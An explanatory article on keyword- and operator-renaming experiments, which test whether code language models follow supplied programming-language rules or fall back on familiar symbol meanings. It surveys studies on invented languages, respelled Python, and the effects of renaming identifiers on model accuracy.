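# Renaming keywords and operators to test whether code models follow program logic

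## Spelling and meaning in programs

Renaming tests are experiments on language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next. An experimenter gives a programming language's reserved words and symbols new spellings, or makes familiar symbols trade meanings, and tells the model what changed. The model then answers questions about programs in the altered language, such as what number a program ends with or whether it breaks a rule. The altered language has the same structure and operations as the original, so a model that works out its answers from the stated rules should do about as well as before, while one that relies on what the symbols usually mean should do worse.

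*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with the sum `2+2`. The answer is 4 under the usual definition of the plus sign, but 0 if the sign is redefined to mean subtraction, even though the expression itself is unchanged. A system that follows the definition changes its answer from 4 to 0, while one that relies on how the expression looks answers 4 both times.

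### What a line of code is made of

Here is a line of Python, one of the most common programming languages:

```
if price > 100: price = price - 20
```

The code takes 20 off any price above 100. The word `if` is a keyword, a word reserved by the language, so programmers can't use it as a name. The signs `>` and `-` are operators, symbols for a comparison and a computation. `price` is an identifier, a name the programmer chose. Replacing all three occurrences with `cost` or `p` would not change what the code does.

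Keywords, operator symbols, names and layout make up the line's surface syntax, its visible spelling. Its semantics is the set of rules that determine what happens when it runs. If `price` holds 120, the computer looks up the value, compares it with 100, finds it larger, subtracts 20 and stores 100 under the same name. If `price` holds 80, the comparison fails and nothing changes. None of these steps depends on how the symbols look. A language designer could spell `if` as `zop` and the minus sign as `§`, and with matching rules the line `zop price > 100: price = price § 20` would still turn 120 into 100.

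Computer scientists write such rules down one operation at a time. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses C\*, a small language that resembles C. One of its rules covers looking up a variable that has a value, and another stops the program with an error if the variable has none. Division likewise has one rule for nonzero divisors and another for zero. The nonzero rule specifies whole-number division, so `7 / 2` gives 3 in C\* but 3.5 in current Python. Two languages can therefore give the same spelling different meanings, and they can also spell the same operation differently.

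*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels: the structure, which defines what the program does, and the names, which help human readers understand what it is for. A reader can tell from the function name `check_won` that the program is probably a game, but the computer would run it identically if the function were called `f7`. Renaming identifiers consistently produces another program in the same language, whereas changing a keyword or an operator produces text in a different language, which nobody can run or reason about reliably without a definition of that language.

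### From text to tree

Before a computer runs a program it has to recover the structure from the text. A first pass cuts the characters into grammatical units. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give the example of `x+1`, which always yields an identifier, an operator and a number, with or without spaces around the plus sign. A parser then arranges the units into a syntax tree, the nested structure that shows which operation applies to what. The official Python documentation's *ast* page prints the tree for `x + y`, which looks like this without a bookkeeping detail:

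```
BinOp(
    left=Name(id='x'),
    op=Add(),
    right=Name(id='y'))
```

`BinOp` stands for an operation on two operands. The tree records the operation as `Add` and doesn't keep the plus sign. If an invented language spelled addition as `★`, its parser could build the same tree from `x ★ y`, and everything downstream of the parser would run as before. C and Python already spell logical "and" differently, as `&&` and `and`, but a parser for either can produce the same kind of node. The tree also omits redundant brackets, so `(x + y)` has the same structure as `x + y`.

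The tree still contains the two variable names as labels, so renaming a variable changes a label. Renaming an operator does not change the tree, as long as the parser recognizes the new spelling and no two operators share a spelling.

### How a language model reads code

A language model has no such parser built in. It reads tokens, which are units of text that a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts according to statistics. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so a frequent word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several. The cuts can fall in odd places. Li and colleagues show a tokenizer that splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot makes no difference to the program, but the tokenizer then produces a dot and the whole word.

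A model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for code, points out that tokens that rarely or never appear in training end up without an adequate embedding. The plus sign doesn't have this problem, but an obscure symbol that replaces it may well have it, and may also take several tokens instead of one. A change of spelling that makes no difference to a parser can therefore make code harder for a language model to process, whether or not the model follows program logic.

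The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training collection contained about 10.6 trillion tokens of web pages, source code and mathematics. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA, breaks down 104 billion tokens of code from public repositories by language. Python accounts for 23.5%, Java for 18.0%, C++ for 7.9% and C for 2.7%, and ten other languages make up the rest.

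In all fourteen languages, a plus sign between two numbers adds them, and `if` introduces a condition. The plus sign can also join pieces of text, and some languages let programmers redefine it for their own data types, but training data hardly ever includes examples where it does anything else with numbers. The symbol also appears alongside evidence of what it does, such as a comment above the line, a test that expects 5 from `add(2, 3)`, or a tutorial that works through the sum. Training therefore gives the model a prior, an expectation such as "`+` adds" that it applies to every new program.

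Training data contains some variety in spelling. The Mellum2 collection, for instance, includes code translated from one programming language into another, so the same computation appears in two forms. A model can learn from these pairs that `&&` and `and` correspond. The pairs do not teach it to separate the plus sign from addition, because the sign means addition in both languages.

### Why a high score leaves the question open

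Ordinary coding tests use keywords and operators with their usual meanings, just as training does. SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies long reported with each new model, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the project's code, writes a change, and passes if a set of hidden tests succeeds. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, the top score was 97.00% in September 2026, and the site that published the ranking had archived the test as saturated.

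Some of a score like that comes from recall, though the rest could come from carefully applying the rules of Python. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human fix or details of the task description word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's reference code alone. The hidden tests for one task required a setting that the task description did not ask for. In its chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that setting.

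New tasks address the problem of recall only if they really are new and their tests are sound, which is hard to ensure. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor benchmark, and scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Even if a model has never seen the test tasks, a correct answer may not show that it reasoned, because a task can be new only in its details. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) illustrates this with school mathematics. A model that has seen three problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can solve the next by matching the pattern, and both receive the same mark. Similarly, public code repositories contain so many loops that add up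 a list and routines that sort one that a model can often predict the output without tracing the steps.

### Keeping the logic and changing the spelling

A renaming test addresses this ambiguity by deliberately breaking the link between symbol and meaning. The researcher applies a renaming map, a one-to-one table from the old keywords and operators to the new ones, and puts the new definitions into the prompt. Without these definitions, a wrong answer would show only that the model had failed to guess what `§` stood for. The model answers the same kind of question under the usual spelling and under the altered one, and the researcher compares its accuracy in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 70% is 20 points.

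The renaming can take two forms. A new-symbol renaming replaces familiar symbols with ones that have no established meaning in code, as when `price - 20` becomes `price § 20`. The model's prior about the minus sign does not help here, so it has to get the meaning from the rules. In a swap, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that `+` means subtraction and `-` means addition, and a model that relies on its prior gets the wrong answer.

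Swaps can also show which definitions a model followed when it gets a program wrong. If the researcher changes only the definitions and leaves the program text alone, the correct result changes too. In the line about prices again, with a starting value of 120 and a rule that `-` adds, the correct result is 140. A model that answers 100 has done the arithmetic correctly but used the ordinary Python meaning of `-` instead of the one in the prompt.

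An interpreter, a program that executes code directly, would score the same on the original and renamed versions once someone had entered the new spellings, so it serves as the benchmark for pure rule-following. If a model matches the interpreter on the original version but not on the renamed one, the most obvious explanation is that it relies on what the keywords and operators usually mean, though more awkward tokens and a longer prompt can also lower accuracy.

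### Memorising, generalising and relying on a prior

A careful renaming test can distinguish between explanations for a model's failure that people often group together by saying the model "just memorised" its training data.

A model memorises when it reproduces a particular text from training. Nwadike and colleagues define memorising as near-exact retrieval of an earlier sequence of tokens, which typically succeeds only if the wording has changed very little. A model generalises when it answers correctly on programs that were not in its training data, using a regularity that covers both old and new cases. It relies on a prior when a learned expectation determines its answer, regardless of the prompt's contents.

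Models often rely on a prior when they generalise, and this is usually harmless. A model that correctly computes `4817 + 256` inside a program nobody had written before has generalised with the help of the prior that `+` adds, which is true in ordinary Python. The prior becomes a problem only when the supplied rules contradict it. Following supplied rules means using the definition in the prompt even then.

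Sorting makes a good example, and Marinov and colleagues use it to introduce the problem. Imagine a routine that runs through a list repeatedly and exchanges two neighbours whenever the left one `>` the right one. With the usual meaning it turns 5, 9, 2 into 2, 5, 9. If the prompt defines `>` as "less than", the same text produces 9, 5, 2. A model that still answers 2, 5, 9 has not followed the definition, but the error alone does not reveal whether it recalled this very example or fell back on the expectation that sorting routines put small numbers first. Finding that out takes a second comparison, with a program and a list that the model cannot have seen. In an idealised form the pattern looks like this:

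| What settles the model's answer | Program from training, usual meanings | New program, usual meanings | New program, swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a particular text | right | wrong | wrong |
| A prior about what the symbols mean | right | right | wrong |
| The supplied rules | right | right | right |

The middle column distinguishes models that memorise from models that generalise, and the last distinguishes models that rely on a prior from models that follow the supplied rules. Ordinary coding tests go no further than the middle column. A model may not fit a single row. It could apply the new definition of `+` on one line and revert to addition ten lines later. It could also apply every definition correctly but lose count in a long loop, so its accuracy under the usual spelling has to serve as the baseline.

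## How an invented language is made from a real one

A renaming test needs correct answers to grade the model against, so someone must be able to run programs in the invented language under the same rules that the model receives. Researchers usually start from a working language and mechanically rename its keywords and operators.

### From the old text to the new one

The following program, in the style of C, adds up the numbers from 1 to 4 and ends with `s` at 10:

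```
s = 0; i = 1;
while (i <= 4) { s = s + i; i = i + 1 }
```

A renaming map might exchange `+` with `-` and `<=` with `>=`. Before applying the map, a script has to split the program into grammatical units, because plain find-and-replace damages programs. Replacing the letters `if` would also change a variable named `diff`, and replacing `<` would break up `<=`. The script also has to look up each unit once in the original and write its replacement to a new text. If it instead changed every `+` to `-` and then every `-` to `+`, the program would have no minus signs left.

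Next comes parsing. The syntax tree shows what job each symbol does where it stands. That makes no difference in this loop, but in a larger language a minus sign can subtract on one line and mark a negative number on the next. Applying the map then gives:

```
s = 0; i = 1;
while (i >= 4) { s = s - i; i = i - 1 }
```

The definitions have to change to match, so the rule that `a + b` gives the sum of `a` and `b` becomes the rule that `a - b` gives their sum. Only the symbol being defined changes, and the arithmetic stays the same. This is easy to get wrong in formal notation because a rule for addition contains two plus signs. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' version, `v1 + v2` appears below a line as program text, and `v3 = v1 + v2` appears above it as ordinary mathematics. A script that changed both plus signs would define `-` as subtraction and leave the language unchanged.

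The renamed program can run either on an interpreter built with a parser that accepts the new spellings or, once translated back, on the ordinary interpreter. Translating back also helps check the renaming, since the round trip should return the original text.

All this can be put as one condition. Write P for a program, R for the rules of its language and r for the renaming map. The construction is correct if, for every program and every input,

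```
run(r(P), r(R)) = run(P, R)
```

The renamed program run under the renamed rules gives the same result as the original program run under the original rules. If the original stops with an error, the renamed program must stop with the same error, and if the original loops forever, the renamed program must too.

The condition fails if the map is not one-to-one. If `+` and `-` both became `★`, nobody could tell whether `5 ★ 3` is 8 or 2. It also fails if a new spelling is already in use. If a script renames `while` to `zop` in a program that already has a variable named `zop`, the parser cannot distinguish the keyword from the variable.

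Running many programs both ways gives good evidence that the condition holds, but a proof covers all programs. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *AI Coders Are Among Us*, give such a proof for SimPy, a respelled Python. They designed SimPy to let models read and write code with fewer tokens, not to test reasoning, but it is a well-documented example of the method applied to a full language. It adds 78 tokens, most of which replace keywords and operators such as `def` and `>=`, and drops punctuation that a parser doesn't need.

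The proof that a program does the same thing in Python and SimPy starts with the smallest pieces and builds up. Each keyword or symbol has exactly one replacement, so both spellings produce the same node in the syntax tree. An `if` statement consists of a condition, a block of code and any further branches. If each of these parts gives the same tree in both languages, so does the whole statement. The same argument applies to loops, functions and everything else, so the whole program has the same tree in both languages, and programs with the same tree do the same thing when they run.

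Sun and colleagues also tested their converter on 623,887 Python files and found that code converted to SimPy and back was unchanged apart from whitespace. The reference solutions to HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, gave the same test results after the round trip as before. A gap remains in principle because no general procedure can decide whether a grammar is ambiguous. The researchers relied on a standard parser generator that reports conflicts, and it found none.

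### Changing the rules but not the text

The swapped loop above changes the program text and the rules together. In the earlier example about prices, only the rules changed, and the correct answer changed with them. Here are the possibilities for the loop, with `s` starting at 0 and `i` at 1:

| What changes | Loop | `s` by the supplied rules | `s` by the usual meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `while (i <= 4) { s = s + i; i = i + 1 }` | 10 | 10 |
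| Text and rules, by a swap | `while (i >= 4) { s = s - i; i = i - 1 }` | 10 | 0 |
| Rules alone, by a swap | `while (i <= 4) { s = s + i; i = i + 1 }` | 0 | 10 |
| Text and rules, by new symbols | `▷ (i ◆ 4) { s = s ★ i; i = i ★ 1 }` | 10 | none |

In the second row, `>=` means "at most" and `-` adds. `i` starts at 1, which is at most 4, so the loop runs, and `s` becomes 1 and `i` becomes 2. `s` then grows to 3, 6 and 10, and the loop stops when `i` reaches 5. Under the standard meanings, the loop would run only while `i` is at least 4, so it would never start and `s` would stay at 0.

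In the third row, the two answers are reversed. The text is the original, but `<=` now means "at least", so the loop never starts and the right answer is 0, while the conventional reading gives 10. Changing only the rules is equivalent to translating the text back through the map and running it in the original language. For a swap, translating back is the same operation as translating forward, so running the third row under the new rules is the same computation as the conventional reading of the second row.

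Each design has a drawback. When the text and rules change together, the computer still takes the same steps through the same values, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a harder calculation. But few programmers would write a loop that counts down from 1 and stops only when the number is at least 4, and a model might do worse partly because such code is rare. Changing only the rules leaves natural-looking code, where the model's priors are most likely to mislead it, but the program now performs a different calculation.

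The example becomes an easier test, because a model only has to apply the new meaning of `<=` to see that the loop never runs. It can then answer 0 without using the new meaning of `+`. Starting `i` at 6 would fix this, because the loop would run three times, subtracting 6, 5 and 4, and end with `s` at −15, whereas the conventional answer would be 0. Swapping operators can also make a program fail or run forever. If multiplication and division trade places, `5 * x` stops with an error when `x` is 0. If only plus and minus trade places, a loop that should count down from 3 to 0 counts up and never ends.

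In their swap, Thimmaiah and colleagues change the rules but not the program text, as in their `2+2` example. Their new-symbol renaming changes both together, and the programs still compute what they did before. They obtain the correct results for both by running the programs under the altered definitions, so the answer keys are sound. But the swap and the renaming differ in more than the choice of symbols, because the swap also changes the calculation.

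The last row of the table has no conventional answer, so a wrong answer there tells us less about what the model did. A model could also guess the correct answer, 10, without reading the definitions, because a loop that starts one variable at 0 and another at 1, has a limit of 4, and keeps combining the two looks like a sum even with strange symbols in it. One way to find out how often this happens is to ask the same question with the definitions removed.

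### What goes wrong in a full language

The loop uses each symbol for one purpose, but real languages reuse symbols. In Python, the minus sign in `a - b` subtracts, while the one in `-3` makes a number negative. If a script replaces every minus sign with a plus sign, `x = -3` becomes `x = +3`, and the rules given to the model must define `+3` as minus three. Rules that define only the two-operand version leave the meaning of `+3` unclear. The word `in` also has two uses. In `if x in items`, it is an operator that tests whether `x` belongs to the collection, but in `for x in items` it separates the loop variable from the collection. Sun and colleagues could delete `in` from `for` loops because the parser can find the boundary without it.

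Redefining `+` also causes trouble with related operations. Python's `+=`, which adds to a variable, is a separate operator, so a language in which `+` subtracts and `+=` still adds would be well defined. But a model that reasonably inferred that `+=` also subtracts would make mistakes. Python also uses `+` to join strings. If the program is rewritten to match the new rules, `"a" - "b"` joins the two strings, but if only the rules change, `"a" + "b"` means subtracting one string from another, which Python does not define.

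An operation must keep its precedence, the order in which operators apply, when its symbol changes. If addition and multiplication trade symbols, the expression `2 + 3 * 4`, which equals 14, becomes `2 * 3 + 4`. The new parser must group `3 + 4` first to get 14, because `+` now means multiplication. A parser that kept the old order would group `2 * 3` first, add to get 5, then multiply by 4 to get 20. In ordinary notation, the new expression equals 10. Swapping plus with minus doesn't require a change in parsing order because they have equal precedence. The tables that Marinov and colleagues and Thimmaiah and colleagues use for C\* mostly swap operators of equal precedence, but both also swap logical "and" with logical "or", which have different precedence in C.

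A script should normally leave the contents of strings alone, so that a program that prints "wait a while" still prints it. Exceptions include Python's formatted strings, which can contain code, and strings that some functions treat as instructions, such as `'rb'` in `open(name, 'rb')`, which opens a file for reading as raw bytes. Comments don't affect the result, but a comment such as "add i to the total" reveals what the strange symbol below it means.

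Built-in functions such as `len`, `print` and `range` aren't keywords in Python, but they are just as familiar, so a program that keeps them still has many recognizable words. In *Supporting non-English development in Python*, a thread on the Python discussion forum, one participant pointed out that keywords are only a small part of a complete translation, which would also have to cover built-in names, the standard modules and their contents, third-party packages, command-line options and special strings. Renaming only some of these can hide relationships between names. The participant's example was `frozendict`, which is deliberately named after the built-in `dict`, a connection that is lost if only `dict` is renamed.

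Making a language more compact can create new ambiguities. Sun and colleagues tried to save tokens by replacing commas with spaces. This turns a list such as `['1', '2']` into `['1' '2']`, but Python already joins strings written side by side. They resolved the conflict by giving string joining its own symbol.

A small language avoids most of these problems, which helps explain why the tests that supply complete rules use one. Thimmaiah and colleagues give another reason for choosing C\* over Python. C\* marks blocks of code with braces, whereas Python uses indentation, so a model would have to work out the structure of Python code from its layout before it could apply any rules.

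### Python in other human languages

People have also respelled Python to let programmers who don't speak English use words from their own language. Building these tools involves the same difficulties as building a renaming test, but at full scale.

*Towards a Universal Python* (Otten, Anastasopoulos and Moran, 2023) introduced UniPy, a prototype that runs Python programs written with non-English terms by translating those terms back into English. It holds two lists of 222 Python terms, one in English and one in the other language. UniPy scans a program for terms from the foreign list, writes a new file with the English ones, runs that file and returns the output. It leaves strings untouched so that the output is the same in every language, and it reverses the order of terms for languages written from right to left.

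The lists took considerable work because human languages don't translate word for word. French negation normally wraps around a phrase, as in *ne ... pas*, whereas Python puts a single `not` in front. The researchers chose *pas* alone after a native speaker told them that people often drop *ne* in conversation. In Spanish, `print` could be a noun, an infinitive or a command, which are all different words, and they chose the command. Google Translate got 86.0% of the 222 terms right in Mandarin and 85.1% in French, but only 32.0% in Kurdish, so native speakers corrected the lists.

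Abbreviations cause much of the difficulty. A follow-up paper, *Automated Python Translation* (Otten, Anastasopoulos and Moran, 2025), reports that Google Translate translated `abs`, Python's absolute value function, as if it meant abdominal muscles. Given five examples, GPT-4 Turbo expanded 93.2% of the terms into the right English phrase. The researchers used this kind of expansion to extend the translations to five of the roughly 137,000 libraries they estimated exist.

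Legesher is an open-source project with the same aim. Its release 0.4.1 has packs for 51 languages and covers the keywords, built-in functions, exceptions and error messages of Python 3.10 to 3.14. A programmer can write the Urdu word for `if`, and the program runs as it would in English. *The Words That Run* (2026), the Legesher newsletter that accompanied the packs' release, explains that native speakers have to check them partly because English relies on capitals, punctuation and spacing to join words into a single name, and other languages need their own conventions.

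Translated keywords are a weakness in a renaming test because a multilingual model can translate them back without a list of the replacements. The Spanish *para*, for example, is new as a Python keyword, but it already means "for". A model can't translate random strings or rare symbols back this way.

### Training on renamed code

Several groups have trained models on respelled code. This indicates how much the familiar spellings matter, but it doesn't test whether a model follows definitions in a prompt, because the model learns the new spellings from thousands of programs.

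Sun and colleagues trained three small models to write SimPy and tested them on HumanEval, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed. Models that learned Python first and then trained on the whole collection again in SimPy did slightly better than models that learned only Python. CodeGen-NL scored 9.15% with the added SimPy training and 7.32% without it, TinyLlama 14.02% and 13.41%, and Pythia 10.00% and 9.76%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap is three problems for CodeGen-NL and one for TinyLlama. The SimPy models had also trained for longer. For CodeGen-NL, the SimPy training added about 100,000 steps to the original 184,000. The results are therefore better evidence that the new spelling did no harm than that it helped.

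Learning SimPy took a lot of text. After training on Python and then on only a tenth of the SimPy collection, TinyLlama solved 3.66% of the problems. This may be partly because the model had to learn embeddings for the 78 new tokens from random starting values.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted to know which features of code make it useful as training data. They collected 120,000 programming instructions with answers in ten languages, including Python, Java and Rust. In one altered copy they replaced every reserved word with nonsense such as `foo` or `quux`, and in another with unrelated words from other human languages. They then trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each copy and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics and code.

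Nearly every alteration lowered the scores. Changes to layout and structure, such as removing all whitespace, lowered them more than changes to words did. This is consistent with the spelling of keywords mattering less than the form of the program, but the changes to words also included renamed variables and edited comments, so the comparison does not isolate the keywords. The printed examples also differ from the description. In one, `if char not in vowels:` becomes `garply i not in baz`, which keeps the reserved words `not` and `in` and changes both variable names.

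The same study included an "imaginary language". The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to invent spellings for keywords, operators, types and function names while keeping a one-to-one correspondence, rather than using a fixed table. In their printed example, `char.lower()` becomes `lower(chr)`, which changes the form of the expression as well as the spelling. A language model can produce varied, plausible code this way, but without a fixed map and a parser, nothing guarantees that two programs use the same invented language or that either still computes the same result as its original.

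A third experiment, Cohere Labs' *Language, Decoded*, used data from Legesher. The team trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on Python files either in their original English or with the reserved words in Chinese, Spanish or Urdu, then tested it on ordinary language tasks. On a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another, with Chinese prompts, the model scored 29.1% before this training. It scored 31.3% after training on 5,000 English files, and 34.6% after training instead on the same files with Chinese reserved words. In Urdu, the model's accuracy at identifying the topic of a text rose by 12.0 points with Urdu reserved words.

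The Chinese result looks less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would score about 33% on XNLI because the test has three possible answers. The model started below that level and ended just above it, so it may mostly have learned to answer in the required format. Format also had a large effect when the team translated entire files into Urdu, including names and comments. The model then scored 15.5% on the topic test under strict marking, but 51.8% when the team accepted answers in Urdu. None of the tasks involved running a program, so the experiment shows something about code as training material and very little about following rules.

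### Renaming the keywords of Isabelle

An experiment in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a renaming test, because the model has to pick up the new spellings from its prompt. The experiment used Isabelle, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Twelve keywords are enough for the 140 algebra problems tested, and the altered version replaces each keyword with a random string. The model received a formal statement of the problem and an informal proof sketch in English, and had to write the formal proof.

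The researchers explained the language in two alternative ways. Some prompts contained eight worked examples, each with a finished proof. Others contained a description of every keyword in English and no proofs at all. The share of problems with a correct proof was as follows:

| Model and help given | Usual keywords | Random strings | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, eight examples | 39.3% | 31.4% | 7.9 |
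| GPT-4, keyword descriptions | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5, eight examples | 30.0% | 9.3% | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5, keyword descriptions | 7.9% | 0% | 7.9 |

GPT-4 fell from 55 solved problems to 44 when it had examples and from 21 to 11 when it only had descriptions, so it kept most of its score in the first case and about half in the second. GPT-3.5 lost more than two thirds of its score with examples and all of it with only descriptions. GPT-4's two drops are similar in points, but the proportion lost is more informative because a low starting score limits how many points a model can lose.

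The models scored about the same when the researchers replaced keywords with synonyms instead of random strings. Having a helpful English meaning apparently made the keywords no easier to use, which suggests that the models had relied on their familiarity with Isabelle's actual wording. GPT-4 also did well on the original version without an explanation of the language, and Patel and colleagues conclude that it had very likely seen Isabelle in training.

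Both models date from 2023, and far stronger ones have replaced them. The task also mixes several skills. A model can fail because it misuses a keyword or because it can't find the proof, and the new strings directly affect only the first. Asking what a given program returns separates these two causes better, but neither this experiment nor the training studies above gave a model the full rules of a respelled Python or Java and asked it that question.

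### What goes into the prompt

The same renamed program can test different abilities depending on what the model receives with it. The most complete option is a full set of rules, as in Marinov and colleagues' prompt, which contains the grammar of C\* in a standard formal notation, a rule for every operation, and the program itself. In principle, someone who had never seen a programming language could work out the answer from this prompt. The prompt's length and notation can lower accuracy on their own, so the baseline test with the usual spelling should include the full rules too.

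A word list is much shorter than a full set of rules. It might state only that `★` stands for `+` and `▷` for `while`, and leave the model to rely on its training for the rest. The model can then translate the program back into the familiar spelling and read it as it normally would, without applying any new definitions. This shortcut is also possible with full rules, because a model can recognize addition in a formal definition, but a word list makes it easier. The descriptions in the Isabelle experiment fall between the two, because they explain what each keyword does instead of naming the one it replaces.

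With examples, the model has to infer the meanings, so the experimenter must choose examples that make this possible. The single example `2 ★ 2 = 4` fits addition, multiplication and raising to a power. Adding `3 ★ 2 = 5` rules out the last two. Examples also show how the parts of a language fit together, which may be why, in Isabelle, they helped so much more than descriptions did. Patel and colleagues also combined the two, adding finished proofs in the renamed language to the descriptions but leaving out the problems those proofs solved. Scores rose with the number of proofs and levelled off after five to seven.

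Finally, the model may get no explanation of the changes. This tests only guessing when the symbols are new, and hardly anything of interest when existing symbols are swapped, because a model that sees `5 - 3` with no hint that the minus sign now adds should answer 2.

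## Changing names while the language stays the same

In many experiments on surface syntax, researchers rename variables, functions and classes, or change a program's layout, but the result is still ordinary Python or Java. Comparing these experiments with keyword and operator renaming helps show which surface features the models use.

### Swapping Python's built-in functions

An early experiment came close to a keyword swap without leaving Python. Built-in functions such as `len`, which gives the length of a list, and `print`, which displays a value, are ordinary names that a program can reassign. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put lines like this one at the top of a program:

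```
len, print = print, len
```

After `print` and `len` swap names, `print(x)` gives the length of `x`, and `len(x)` displays it. A model completing a function that should display the length of `x` must now write `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` itself and then stop with an error, because displaying `x` returns no value that has a length.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public projects, each with a short description and at least two built-ins. Above each function, they added a line that swapped two of its built-ins. They then measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, or to a version corrected by exchanging the two names.

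Every model preferred the wrong version every time. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, larger models tended to prefer it more strongly, a pattern called inverse scaling. The preference changed little with size in Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had trained on code. OpenAI's Codex models seemed to improve with size, but there were only two.

Chat models did not report probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would score about 50%. Anthropic's Claude models scored between 10% and 18%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%. Scores this far below chance mean the models systematically chose the familiar code, as expected from a prior about `len` and `print`. GPT-4 still answered incorrectly when the researchers tried to hint at the solution over several rounds of conversation.

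The probability test was harsh in some ways. The wrong version was published code that the models may have seen in training, while the corrected version was new. The models also couldn't use chain-of-thought, because they were only rating a fixed text. All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Later studies have mostly asked models to explain, run or repair programs with new names, and have found much smaller effects that depend on the task and on the names.

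### Four ways to rename a program

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues compared four kinds of renaming. They replaced names with numbered placeholders, such as `var1`; strings of characters that look nearly alike; terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`; or misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The programs came from the benchmarks ClassEval, which has larger pieces of Python with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which has solutions to programming-contest problems.

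In one task, models summarised what code was for, and GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100. On whole classes from ClassEval, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after the renaming, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the renaming it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. On LiveCodeBench, no model lost more than 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.7. The contest code in LiveCodeBench already used short names, with a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval.

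A model may follow a program's logic and still write a worse summary after the names are changed. A program's purpose depends partly on the people who use it, and the names may be the only record in the code of what they use it for.

Predicting a program's output is a stricter test, because names have no effect on the answer. These are the shares of correct first answers on 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench programs:

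| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues take the drops in performance as a sign that models use names as a shortcut, but look-alike strings hurt all four models more than misleading names did. If the models mainly used names to guess what the code does, misleading names should have done the most harm. Part of the loss therefore probably comes from difficulty telling variables apart, which a human reader would have too.

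DeepSeek V3 showed the same pattern on ClassEval, where its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with look-alike strings but by no more than 4.5 points with any other renaming. Llama 4 Maverick did 2.3 points better with placeholders than with the original names. This part of the test had only 37 programs, so differences of a few points mean little.

Familiar names may also trigger recall. When the researchers changed the inputs of the LiveCodeBench programs, GPT-4o gave the output for the old input in 13 cases with the original names, but in only two with misleading names.

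### Missing names and misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, separately measured the effects of placeholder names, which remove a clue, and misleading names, which add a false one. They took the misleading names from another program chosen at random. They then showed the model two descriptions, one of the actual program and one of the program that had supplied the names, and asked which fitted the code.

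With the original names, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time. Placeholders left that figure unchanged, but borrowed names lowered it to 76.11%. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also lost almost nothing with placeholders, and lost 20 to 25 points with borrowed names. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 92.84% to 81.35% with placeholders and to 52.39% with borrowed names, which is close to guessing. The three stronger models could evidently recognize what the code did without descriptive names, but borrowed names often led them to choose wrongly.

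Writing code gave a similar result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly completed 86.22% of partly written functions with the original names, 89.37% with placeholders and 57.48% with borrowed names.

Shen and colleagues also ran a test in which names should hardly matter. They asked three models to identify the type (such as number or list) of 317 variables, all chosen because the surrounding code made the type clear. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This suggests that names have less influence when the nearby code makes the answer clear, although the researchers changed only one name per program in this test and many in their others.

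In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave small open models the output-prediction tasks that 50 computer science undergraduates had attempted in an earlier study. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B followed the same pattern, with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The other five models never reached 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

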